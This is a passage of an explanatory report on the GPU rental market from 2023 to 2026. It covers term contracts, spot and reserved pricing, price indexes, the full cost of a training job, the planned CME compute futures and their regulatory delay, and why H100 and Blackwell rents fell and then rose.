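| Lambda 1-Click Clusters | 512 or more than 2,000 GPUs, depending on the Lambda page | 2 weeks to 1 year | No fixed period; Lambda must approve the request | Before payment |
| SF Compute | Thousands of nodes, with staff arranging the larger deals | 1 hour to several years | None if a matching offer exists | Unfilled orders at any time; purchased hours only by resale |

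### Term contracts

For a term contract, the customer and the provider's sales team negotiate the price, the length, the start date and the share payable in advance. The provider then assigns or builds the cluster. Term contracts suit work that will keep the GPUs busy for months, such as continuous model development or a service with steady traffic.

SemiAnalysis reports that most large neoclouds want contracts of at least one year and prefer two or three. Start-ups built around AI and smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years. The largest labs sign for four or five years, often for clusters that draw 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. At that size, they can help design the cluster, including its storage and network, and the provider can use the signed contract to borrow the money to build the cluster.

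Smaller customers sometimes have to negotiate too. Hyperbolic's *Reserved Clusters FAQ* describes a typical minimum of eight GPUs for one month, starting at about $10,000. That comes to $1.71 per GPU-hour if the GPUs run all month, though the real price depends on the chip. Even for a reservation this short, the customer has to ask for a quote. Google also handles some large reservations through account managers and charges for the whole period, whether or not the customer uses the capacity, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*.

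### How sellers set prices

On-demand providers change their posted prices only when utilisation is far from where they want it. They cut the price if too many machines are idle, and raise it if all are busy and they expect customers to stay at a higher price. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour and demand rises from 600 to 950. Its revenue rises by 58 per cent while its posted price stays at $3. SemiAnalysis therefore prefers utilisation as a guide to demand, and finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

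Some customers may accept a higher price to know it in advance, as McDougall and colleagues point out when explaining the limits they set on bills in their own pricing scheme.

Spot and auction prices respond much faster, and a spot machine can cost more than a reserved one. SemiAnalysis reported that customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s at AWS. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a price of $12.36 for a reserved B200 in AWS's US commercial regions from July.

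AWS's Capacity Block prices fall between a posted rate and an auction, but are much closer to a posted rate. *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* says the price depends on supply and demand at the time of purchase, but AWS also posts a list of rates and revises it every few months. In January 2026, it raised the hourly rate for an eight-H200 machine from $34.61 to $39.80. InfoQ (2026) quotes the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who pointed out that the increase was the same in every region and called it "a policy decision, not supply/demand". According to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*, Amazon says it adjusts the rates quarterly based on expected market conditions. Both descriptions can be true, since AWS can respond to demand by making a policy decision every quarter.

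Converge Digest reports that AWS raised the rates again on 1 July, by about 20 per cent. A customer pays the rate in force on the day of purchase, so someone who booked an August block in late June avoided the increase.

Larger orders can cost less per GPU, whereas in Kyle's model buying more pushes the price up. One large customer takes less sales work than many small ones and leaves fewer machines to rent out. Lambda charges $6.16 per GPU-hour for a cluster of 16 H100s, $5.85 for 64 and $5.54 for 256. The largest cluster is therefore 10 per cent cheaper per GPU-hour than the smallest, but a customer can only get that discount if Lambda has 256 GPUs free.

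The other terms of a term contract change along with its price. SemiAnalysis reports that until late 2025 providers competed on price to keep their machines busy. By early 2026 they could demand longer contracts and larger advance payments, and choose start and end dates to suit their own stock. Some customers had come to accept advance payments of more than 20 per cent, which were once unusual in contracts of four years or longer. Such changes raise the real cost even when the quoted rent stays the same. At 10 per cent interest, paying a full year in advance costs about 5 per cent more than paying monthly, so a quoted rent of $3 is equivalent to about $3.15.

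## Reading the price of a GPU-hour

In 2026, an hour on an H100 cost from about $2 to more than $10. The chips were nearly identical, and the price depended mostly on who carried the risk of idle machines, what the seller included with the chip, and how well the customer could negotiate.

### Why one chip has many prices

In a June 2026 snapshot, hyperscalers' H100s averaged about $10.08 per GPU-hour on-demand and $2.87 on spot, a discount of 71.5 per cent. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the same discount for spot machines at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. The three providers give 30 to 120 seconds' notice before taking a spot machine back.

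The hyperscalers' spot discount looks large partly because their on-demand price is high. Suppose interruptions waste 16 per cent of a spot job's time, as in the earlier checkpoint example. Each useful hour then costs $2.87 ÷ 0.84 = $3.42, a third of the hyperscalers' on-demand price. But that is only 3 per cent less than the median on-demand rate that providers advertised in mid-October, which was $3.53 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A customer who can choose any provider may therefore save very little by using hyperscaler spot.

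Hyperscalers can probably charge more because many customers already keep their data and other software there, and moving is expensive. Large customers often negotiate discounts from the posted rate.

The network between the GPUs also affects the price. Lambda's 64-GPU cluster costs $5.85 per GPU-hour, well above the October median, but the price includes fast links between nodes and fixed dates. The H100 comes as an SXM module for eight-GPU nodes and also as a slower card that fits an ordinary server, so a surprisingly low quote may be for the card.

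The table gives prices per GPU-hour in 2026. The AWS and Lambda rates are the companies' own. The H100 contract range comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and IntuitionLabs collected the B200 on-demand and contract prices. The "implied" prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind them.

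| Seller and form of rental | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers, on-demand | $10.08 average (June) | — |
| Hyperscalers, spot | $2.87 average (June) | — |
| AWS, short reservation | $5.19 (US rate from July) | $12.36 (US rate from July) |
| Lambda, short reservation of 16 to 256 GPUs | $5.54 to $6.16 (October) | — |
| Advertised on-demand rates | $3.53 median (12–18 October) | $4.99 to $6.04 at specialist clouds (July) |
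| Neoclouds, completed rentals | $2.74 (16 October) | — |
| Implied price, type of seller not stated | $2.95 (28 November) | $9.52 (28 November) |
| Term contract | $2.10 to $2.70 (April) | from $2.25 for 36 months (July) |

The length of the commitment can affect the hourly price more than the choice of chip does. The cheapest three-year B200 contract costs less per hour than a typical on-demand H100, although the B200 is a generation newer.

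### What the price indexes measure

SemiAnalysis publishes hourly price indexes for the H100, A100 and B200. It collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, reduces each provider's prices to one figure an hour, and takes an average that gives hyperscalers more weight. It favours prices that move with the market over fixed list prices. A cap screens out implausible jumps, and if a provider's data go missing, the index uses the last accepted price for a limited time. For the H100 only, SemiAnalysis also includes its own surveys of contract prices, phasing in each new survey.

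This makes the index steady, but it can hide a change in one part of the market. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the H100 index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's contract range rose by more than a third, from $1.70 to $2.35. Someone negotiating a contract who watched only the index would have missed that increase. The index's hyperscaler data also seem to be mostly spot prices, since a heavy weight on on-demand rates near $10 would have pushed the index well above $2.80. SemiAnalysis doesn't publish the exact inputs or weights.

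Silicon Data publishes daily indexes. It gathers prices from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals and converts them into a standard hourly rate, according to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The indexes behind the planned CME futures cover only on-demand rents at companies other than hyperscalers, as CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains. They therefore leave out term contracts, which make up most GPU rentals by value. An on-demand index can also show a price at which no GPUs are available. SemiAnalysis's price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

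The $2.74 figure for mid-October comes from an index of completed neocloud rentals that gives more weight to larger rentals and adjusts extreme prices. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, taken before the week was over. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, because they use different data and periods.

A gap like this can arise even if every customer pays the list price. Suppose three providers charge $2.50, $3.50 and $4.50 per GPU-hour, and customers rent 8,000 hours from the cheapest and 1,000 from each of the others. The median list price is $3.50, but the average price paid is $2.80. Private discounts would widen the gap.

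Ornn also sells GPU price data. To compare an Ornn figure with the others, a reader needs to know whether it records completed rentals or asking prices, which sellers it covers and how heavily it weights large rentals.

Published B200 prices differ much more. SemiAnalysis's index was $3.68 in April, specialist clouds charged $4.99 to $6.04 in July, and the implied price in late November was $9.52. Rents may have risen in that time, but timing can't explain the whole difference. Two late-November figures for the B300 are $7.19 and $10.85, and the higher one comes from the same series as the $9.52 B200 price. That series also shows the H200 rising 14.7 per cent in a single week, which may mean that it is based on few deals. Until the source of the implied prices is clear, quotes from several providers are a better guide to what a B200 costs.

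The best measure depends on the question:

- **Renting a few GPUs this week.** Use the posted prices of providers that have machines free. An index can't show whether any are available.
- **Judging a quote.** Use an index of completed rentals, and allow for the network, the size of the order and the type of seller. With the index at $2.74, a neocloud asking $3.50 for a single on-demand H100 may have room to come down.
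- **Negotiating a term contract.** Use a survey of contracts of the same length. On-demand indexes can move differently.
- **Following the market over time.** Use one index throughout. Switching from the October list median to the transaction index would look like a 22 per cent fall in rents even if no price had changed.

### The full cost of a job

A customer pays for more hours than the job uses, and for more than GPUs:

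full cost = price × GPUs × (useful hours + idle hours + hours lost to failures) + storage + data transfer.

Suppose a team needs 64 H100s for 200 hours of training and can rent them at $3.53 per GPU-hour. As in the earlier example, each checkpoint is 980 gigabytes and takes 3.3 minutes to write. The fees and failure rate below are assumed for illustration, and a real customer would need to replace them with the provider's figures.

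- **Idle time.** The team spends 10 hours installing and testing software. The job finishes in the evening, and the machines stay on for another 14 hours until someone checks the result.
- **Failed nodes.** Each node fails once in 40 days on average, so one of the eight fails every five days. Replacing it takes four hours, during which the team keeps paying for the whole cluster. If the job saves a checkpoint every 3.6 hours, it loses about 6.4 per cent of its time to saving, repeated work and waiting. The 200 hours become about 214.
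- **Storage.** Ten terabytes of training data and ten checkpoints take up about 20 terabytes. The team keeps them for a month at 7 cents per gigabyte.
- **Data transfer.** The team's previous provider charges 8 cents per gigabyte to move the training data out. The new provider charges the same for downloading the final checkpoint.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful computing | 12,800 | $45,180 |
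| Idle time | 1,536 | $5,420 |
| Failures and checkpoints | 870 | $3,070 |
| Storage | — | $1,400 |
| Data transfer | — | $880 |
| Total | 15,206 | $55,950 |

The full cost is $4.37 per useful GPU-hour, 24 per cent above the quoted price. Idle time accounts for half of the extra cost and is the easiest part to reduce. A script that shut the machines down when the job finished would save about $3,160. Copying the training data before the GPUs start would also help. Ten terabytes take at least 2.2 hours to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and 64 idle GPUs cost about $500 in that time.

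A minimum reservation length can add far more to the bill than any of these items. The job occupies the cluster for about 238 hours. A ten-day AWS Capacity Block for 64 GPUs at $5.19 per GPU-hour would cost $79,700 before storage and transfer, and would leave less than two hours to spare. Lambda's shortest reservation is two weeks, so the same number of GPUs at $5.85 would cost $125,800, and the team would have no use for the last 98 hours. On-demand is clearly cheaper here, but only if a provider has 64 well-connected GPUs free at that price.

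The cost of a job depends as much on how fast it runs as on the hourly rent. A job at $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost the same as one at $3.53 if it took 29 per cent longer, which could easily happen with a slow network. It is therefore worth paying for a short test run on each provider's machines before a large job.

### What a GPU future would fix

A future is a contract that fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), a notice from 11 August, described one for the H100 and one for the B200, both due to start trading on 5 October. Customers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months. Each contract would cover 730 hours, so a one-cent change in the hourly rent would change its value by $7.30. The exchange's fees for a non-member, including settlement, would be less than a cent per GPU-hour.

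Suppose a company will need 64 H100s for a month next spring and buys 64 contracts at $3.00. If the index settles at $3.80, the company receives

$0.80 × 730 × 64 = $37,376.

If its own rent has also risen to $3.80, this payment covers the increase, and the GPUs still cost the company $3.00 an hour. If the index settles at $2.40, the company loses $28,032 on the contracts but saves the same amount on rent. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that a data-centre operator, which worries about prices falling, could sell futures to secure its income. Don Wilson, a trading entrepreneur quoted in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026), expects such tools to lower the cost of capital. That could happen if lenders charged less interest to operators with more predictable income.

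The contract settles in cash, so the company would still need a reservation or a term contract to be sure of having GPUs next spring.

The hedge also works only to the extent that the company's own rent follows the index. For example, an index of on-demand rents at neoclouds might not have moved when AWS raised its Capacity Block rates in July. According to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026), the exchanges are developing rival contracts around different price benchmarks. A hedger would therefore have to choose the contract whose benchmark is closest to its own rentals.

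A futures contract also doesn't help a customer whose plans change. Jasper Zhang, chief executive of Hyperbolic, argues that a company can protect itself against rising rents and still end up paying for reserved machines it no longer needs. He proposes a resale market for these reservations, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026).

### The delay at the regulator

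The 5 October launch did not go ahead as planned. On 19 August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked the public how exchanges should handle contracts on computing power. Comments were due by 20 October. The request proposed no new rules, according to Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*. But the CFTC stopped exchanges from listing such contracts until the comment period ended, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*, which cites Bloomberg.

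*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. Kalshi then withdrew its contracts. On 23 October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later", according to *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026).

The CFTC's extended review of CME's contracts ran until 9 November. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November. CME's undated product page lists the launch as "later this year", subject to regulatory review. Anyone planning to use these futures will need to check first whether CME has opened trading.

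### Is compute becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as interchangeable no matter who produces it, such as wheat of a given grade. Duffy called compute "the new oil of the 21st century" in a statement that Markets Media carried in May. CME would profit from trading in compute, so the comparison also promotes its business.

The market's development offers better evidence. Most programs written for one provider's H100s will run on another's with little change. Several firms publish daily or hourly prices, and SF Compute's customers already trade standard blocks of time. Hedgeweek reports that in October four exchanges were seeking approval for futures, and the broker BGC Group had set up a division to trade second-hand computing capacity.

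In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC takes the preliminary view that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough for a normal futures market. Parties to private deals also tend to keep their prices secret.

Other markets have solved the problem of differences in quality. Grain exchanges defined grades and standard places of delivery so that buyers didn't need to inspect every load. A GPU exchange could likewise specify the chip version, network, location and minimum uptime. This is easier for a single GPU or node than for a cluster, whose value also depends on how its nodes are linked.

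The CFTC also asks whether providers could manipulate an index by changing their own posted rates. Suppose an index averages 34 providers equally, and one of them has bought 10,000 futures contracts. If that provider raises its posted price by 34 cents, the index rises by one cent and the provider gains $73,000 on its futures. The increase costs it little if few of its customers pay the posted rate. An index of completed rentals is harder to move because someone has to pay the higher price. Even so, two companies could arrange a false deal. Ornn argues that existing US law can deal with manipulation if exchanges design their contracts properly (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

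Futures prices form differently for GPU-hours because they can't be stored. If a barrel of oil costs $70 today and storing it for a year costs $8.50 including interest, a one-year future should not stay far above $78.50, because traders would buy oil, store it and sell the future until the gap closed. They can't do this with GPU-hours, so if an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour today, a one-year future could trade at $2 or $4, depending on what traders expect.

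Long leases provide a weaker link. A trader could lease GPUs for a year at $2.50, sell futures for the same months at $3.50 and rent the machines out by the hour. The trader would earn about a dollar per GPU-hour as long as the machines stayed rented at prices close to the index, but would lose money on every idle hour. Futures prices could therefore stay out of line with lease prices for a long time.

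Electricity, which the CFTC mentions as a precedent, has a futures market even though it is hard to store. But the grid blends power from many generators into one product, and no network does the same for GPUs in different data centres. Unlike electricity, GPUs also become obsolete. CME's furthest H100 contract would expire about seven years after NVIDIA announced the chip, and by then few customers may still be paying rents that the contract could usefully track.

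## Why H100 rents fell in 2024 and rose in 2026

H100 rents were high when the chip reached customers in 2023 because there were few machines. They fell sharply in 2024, hit a low in late 2025 and then rose again. The table's prices for the first two years are from *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 essay by Cheah, a co-founder of Featherless.AI, which runs open-weight models on rented GPUs. The contract prices are from SemiAnalysis, and the last two rows are from EconoTimes.

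| Date | Form of rental | H100 price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Rental without a large advance payment | $4.70 to over $8 | 21,300 to under 12,500 |
| Start of 2024 | Rates at several providers, terms not stated | about $2.85 | 35,100 |
| August 2024 | Auctions of small blocks, for days or weeks | $1 to $2 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | 58,800 |
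| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | 42,600 |
| October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | 36,500 |
| November 2026 | Implied price, terms not stated | $2.95 | 33,900 |

Only the two one-year contract prices are directly comparable, and they show a rise of 38 per cent in five months. Comparing the $8 rate of 2023 with the $1 rate of August 2024 would exaggerate the fall, because the $1 rate applied only to small blocks of leftover time.

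### The shortage of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the H100 arrived in March 2023. Sellers pitched it as having three times the power of an A100 at twice the price. Start-ups were raising large sums to build their own models, and many needed a trained model to show investors before the next funding round. Some paid over $8 an hour to rent an H100. The wait to buy new ones peaked at six months or more.

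Cheah puts the cost of installing an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, including its share of the server and network. At $4.70 an hour, a GPU that was always rented earned $41,200 a year and paid for itself in about 15 months. Cheah's claim that owners could then collect over $100,000 per GPU per year can't be right, because even $8 an hour comes to only $70,100.

Providers that remembered GPU rents crashing after earlier cryptocurrency mining booms did not rely on high prices lasting. They pushed customers into contracts of three to five years at $4 an hour or more, and typically required 50 to 100 per cent of the money in advance. Many start-ups accepted because this got them to the front of the queue for a new cluster.

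### Why rents fell in 2024

Cheah's explanation begins with late deliveries. Customers had ordered H100s throughout the shortage, but shipments ran months behind. Many of the machines then arrived together, when newer chips were already on the way.

Resale then pushed prices down further. A start-up with a three-year contract often finished training its model long before the contract ended. It had already paid for the machines or owed the rent regardless, so any income from them was better than none. A company paying $4 an hour could sensibly sublet at $1.50, a price that would ruin a provider still paying for new servers. Much of this capacity came in clusters of 8 to 64 nodes and reached the market through companies such as SF Compute, Together.ai and Vast.ai. Auctions and open listings made the undercutting worse.

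Demand for mid-sized clusters was falling at the same time. Good open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3, let smaller companies fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning usually needs one node and rarely more than four, while training even a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 16 or more. Cheah estimates that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more nodes to train new models, while there were more than 50 H100 clusters of that size.

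The largest developers, such as Meta and xAI, did need big clusters, but they had outgrown those available to rent and were building their own. Buying also had an accounting advantage, because servers count as assets while rent counts as an expense.

Customers who only wanted to run models had cheaper alternatives too. NVIDIA's L40S had about a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, or 67 per cent more performance per dollar, though it worked poorly for training across several nodes. AMD and Intel sold competing chips, and former cryptocurrency miners were renting out old graphics cards that could run small models.

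Rents had already dropped to about $2.85 by the start of 2024, but Meta didn't release Llama 3 until April. The arrival of delayed machines therefore better explains the first part of the fall, and fine-tuning and resale better explain the second. Cheah's count of training teams is a personal estimate. Featherless.AI benefits from cheap GPUs, and the essay's claim that GPUs had become a commodity supports the company's strategy of not buying any.

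Large clusters kept more of their value. Cheah expected those with InfiniBand to keep renting for $2.90 or more, because customers who needed one had no substitute. Someone renting a single node could get a much better deal than someone renting 500.

### What an owner needed to charge

Cheah calculated what return a new H100 would bring at different rents. The model assumes an installed cost of $50,000, a life of five years and a GPU that is rented out every hour. It also assumes that the rent gradually falls to half its starting level, so the average over the five years is 75 per cent of the starting rent. Total income is

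starting rent × 0.75 × 43,800 hours = starting rent × 32,850.

Cheah concludes that an owner loses money if the starting rent is below $1.65 and does worse than the stock market below $2.85.

The lower threshold is easy to reproduce. An H100 with its share of the server uses roughly a kilowatt, which costs about $4,400 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner therefore has to collect $54,400 over 32,850 rented hours, or $1.66 an hour.

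The upper threshold is more doubtful. At $2.85, the GPU earns $93,600, or about $89,200 after electricity. Cheah puts the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which an investment would just break even, at barely above 10 per cent. That is close to the 12 per cent a year at which $50,000 would grow to $89,200 in five years. But rent comes in throughout the five years, with the largest amounts first. Counting each year's income when it arrives gives a return of about 27 per cent, and a starting rent of $2.08 is then enough for 10 per cent.

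The calculation seems to make a second large error, assuming the GPU is always rented, which offsets much of the first. If customers rent it only 80 per cent of the time, the starting rent needed for a 10 per cent return rises to about $2.59. Staff, repairs and cooling would raise it further. The $2.85 threshold was therefore a reasonable warning for an owner with some idle machines.

The steep decline in rents in 2024 did not continue. Starting from $2.85 in October 2024, Cheah's model would put the rent at $2.28 two years later. The essay calls even this optimistic, because rents were then falling by at least 40 per cent a year, which would have taken the price to $1.03 or less. The price did dip well below Cheah's path during those two years, but completed neocloud rentals cost $2.74 in October 2026.

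Suppose someone bought an H100 for $50,000 in October 2024 and rented it out constantly at an average of $2 an hour. After two years, the owner would have recovered $33,300 after paying for electricity. Selling the GPU at the March 2026 second-hand price of $18,500 would have brought the total to just over the purchase price, before interest and staff costs. If the owner instead kept renting it out, at $2.74 an hour, they would recover the remaining $16,700 in about nine months.

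Cheah's advice not to buy was therefore sound for an investor who wanted a quick return, but Cheah was too pessimistic about the chip's later years. For customers, the advice to rent instead worked well until the end of 2025. After that, rents rose, which hurt customers who had counted on always finding cheap machines.

### The low point in 2025

Posted rates at the largest cloud companies took longer to fall. In June 2025 AWS cut its on-demand price for eight-H100 machines by 44 per cent, from about $12.30 to $6.90 per GPU-hour in the US. This was ten months after small blocks became available for under $2. Even the new rate was four times the $1.70 that a one-year contract cost in October.

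SemiAnalysis reports that most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling because NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300), did the same work more cheaply. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that GPUs would last six years. If a $50,000 GPU is worth nothing after four years, it loses $12,500 of value a year. A provider that spreads the cost over six years records a loss of only about $8,300 a year, which overstates its profits.

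Prices for the new chips seemed to support the pessimists. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows Ornn's price index, found that by November 2025 a B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more to rent than an H200, because supply had grown so much. Customers could get a much faster chip for almost the same rent, so they should have had little reason to rent an H100.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Demand for H100s stayed steady in late 2025 and then grew. The one-year contract price passed $2 by late January 2026 and rose another 15 to 20 per cent by the second half of February. SemiAnalysis expected a similar rise in March, but the midpoint of its contract range for April was $2.40, so the price had nearly levelled off by then.

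SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 rise mostly to demand for running models. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot, and several may work at the same time. Anthropic's annualised revenue, driven by its coding agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. People were also generating and revising many images and videos, and more companies were running open-weight models. H100s remained good value for training, so the new chips did not make them redundant.

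Supply also grew more slowly than planned because memory became more expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, the contract prices of two common types of memory chip were on course to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters because they found that the clusters would no longer earn enough.

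Of these two causes, demand probably came first. Memory prices had been climbing for several quarters but shot up only in January, when the H100 contract price was already about 18 per cent above its low. Servers also take months to arrive, so decisions in January not to buy them could hardly explain a shortage in February. JPMorgan estimated in June that the industry would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If shipments grew by 61 per cent and rents still rose, demand must have grown even faster.

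Large AI developers made the shortage worse by renewing their contracts for old H100 and H200 clusters while waiting for new ones, so those machines never returned to the market. Cloud companies rushed to order hardware before it became more expensive, which raised server prices again.

Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Many contracts from 2023 cost $4 or more, and few customers would pay that again when a new one-year contract cost $2.35. Those who renewed probably had unusually cheap contracts or clusters they could not easily replace. Still, the renewals show that a three-year-old H100 could earn its original rent, which almost nobody had expected in 2024.

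SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to rise than fall. It argued that AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, so customers could pay much more before demand weakened. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from a busy market.

Blackwell rents rose much more than H100 rents. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. Tunguz links the jumps to new AI models, because every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a rise. This is weak evidence, since AI companies release models so often that almost any rise would fall near a release. A more specific argument is that models need more memory to read longer texts, and the newer chips have more.

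Prices for the H200 support the memory explanation. The H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. EconoTimes reports implied prices in late November of $6.88 an hour for the H200 and $2.95 for the H100. Even SpaceX's discounted H200s, described below, cost much more than H100s. Customers were apparently paying a large premium for memory, and work that fitted on an H100 was much cheaper to run there.

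Tunguz also argues that short-term prices move about 90 days before contract prices. In early 2026 the order looks more like the reverse, since H100 contract prices were rising by January while the B200 index was still low in early March. These are different chips, so the comparison doesn't settle the question, but a buyer who waited for the B200 index to rise before signing an H100 contract would have missed the best rates.

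### Falling Blackwell rents in late 2026

The first clear signs of a fall came in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese news item, describes a SemiAnalysis report on the rocket company SpaceX, which also rents out GPUs on a large scale. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. Small customers had been paying extra because machines were scarce, and most of that premium had gone.

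SpaceX was also looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 H200s from early 2027, because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease. It was asking about $5 an hour per GPU, or about $180 million a month for the whole cluster. The hourly price was 23 per cent below Ornn's figure of $6.53 for completed H200 rentals, which, according to the news item, suggests that SpaceX expects rents to fall. But the lower price may just be a bulk discount, since SpaceX had recently charged large customers 20 to 35 per cent less than small ones for Blackwell chips.

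Ornn's index showed declines across the newer chips. By about 23 November, the B300 had fallen 24 per cent from its mid-October peak, the H200 16 per cent and the B200 9 per cent. The US B300 rent used in the earlier break-even table fell by only 7 per cent between October and late November. The B200's decline was also small compared with the earlier rise:

| Date in 2026 | B200 price on Ornn's index |
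| --- | --- |
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Second half of April | $4.95 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| 8 November (peak) | about $9.95 |
| About 23 November | $9.07 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

*Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article from 5 December, gives the September and December figures. It also reports that SemiAnalysis's B200 index rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same three months. The two indexes differed by more than $2, but both were well above their September values in December.

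The new US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips may have added to the fall, because data centres in Southeast Asia lost customers. But they can't have started it, because rents for all three chips peaked before the rule of 16 November, the B300's by about a month. Ornn's head of markets said the rule caused a single small dip in on-demand rents, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no effect on demand.

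The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the rule might return a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, too little to cause a serious glut. A gigawatt is enough to run roughly 480,000 GPUs in large GB300 clusters. JPMorgan's estimate for 2026 shipments is more than 30 times that number, although it includes many smaller chips.

Musk said on 28 November that SpaceX's rentals of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in denying that SpaceX's rents are falling, but large clusters also held their value better in 2024. The price of small rentals matters more to most renters, since few need 5,000 GPUs.

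Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). If many do so, they will have the same reason to undercut providers as the start-ups of 2024 had.

#### Demand for AI when tokens get cheaper

Whether rents fall further depends partly on how much customers will spend on AI. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how token prices dropped in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. On Ornn's figures, Anthropic's average price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million tokens between late August and late November, while the B200 rent rose by 48 per cent. A company that rented B200s and sold tokens at Anthropic's average price would have needed about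 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour in late November as in late August to earn the same income per dollar of rent.

Phillips's conclusion that AI companies are losing more and more money on what they sell doesn't follow from the two prices alone. Better software and smaller models can let a GPU produce many more tokens. Large AI companies also rent mostly on long contracts, so a rise in short-term rents doesn't immediately affect their costs.

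Investors who expect AI spending to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox, the idea that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. Data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, suggest that this stopped happening for a time. Token spending on its platform jumped 42 per cent in July but grew only 1.5 per cent in August and September combined, and 1.65 per cent in October. The heaviest users slowed down first. Ramp says the slowdown happened because a fairly cheap model is good enough for much of the work that businesses do.

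More recent figures were stronger. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12 per cent higher than a month earlier, because a 27 per cent rise in use outweighed an 11 per cent fall in price. Ramp's figures cover only US businesses on its platform, so they leave out consumers and the GPUs that AI companies use for training.

SemiAnalysis told clients that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown", Parekh reports, but it did not think the industry had peaked. In its financial model, it assumes about $12 an hour for the GB300, NVIDIA's high-end Blackwell product, and SpaceX's new prices for small Blackwell clusters were still partly in line with that. Smaller neoclouds are under more pressure, since they often borrow against their GPUs and depend on short-term customers. When rents fall, lenders will lend less against the same machines.

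### Choosing when to rent, and for how long

The timing of a contract can affect its price more than negotiation does. Renting 64 H100s for a year cost about $953,000 at the October 2025 contract price and $1.32 million at the March 2026 price. A customer who waited those five months, and could still find GPUs available, paid $364,000 more.

Committing at the wrong time can be even more expensive. A start-up that signed a three-year contract in 2023 for 64 H100s at $4 an hour each was paying $1.15 per GPU-hour above the going rate by early 2024, or about $645,000 a year. It could recover part of the cost by subletting, but only at the lower market rent.

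Customers want long contracts when rents are low and short ones when rents are high, while providers want the opposite. In both 2023 and early 2026, providers used the shortage to demand longer terms and larger advance payments, so customers tended to make their longest commitments when rents were highest. During the glut, customers had more choice but little reason to commit, because they expected rents to fall further.

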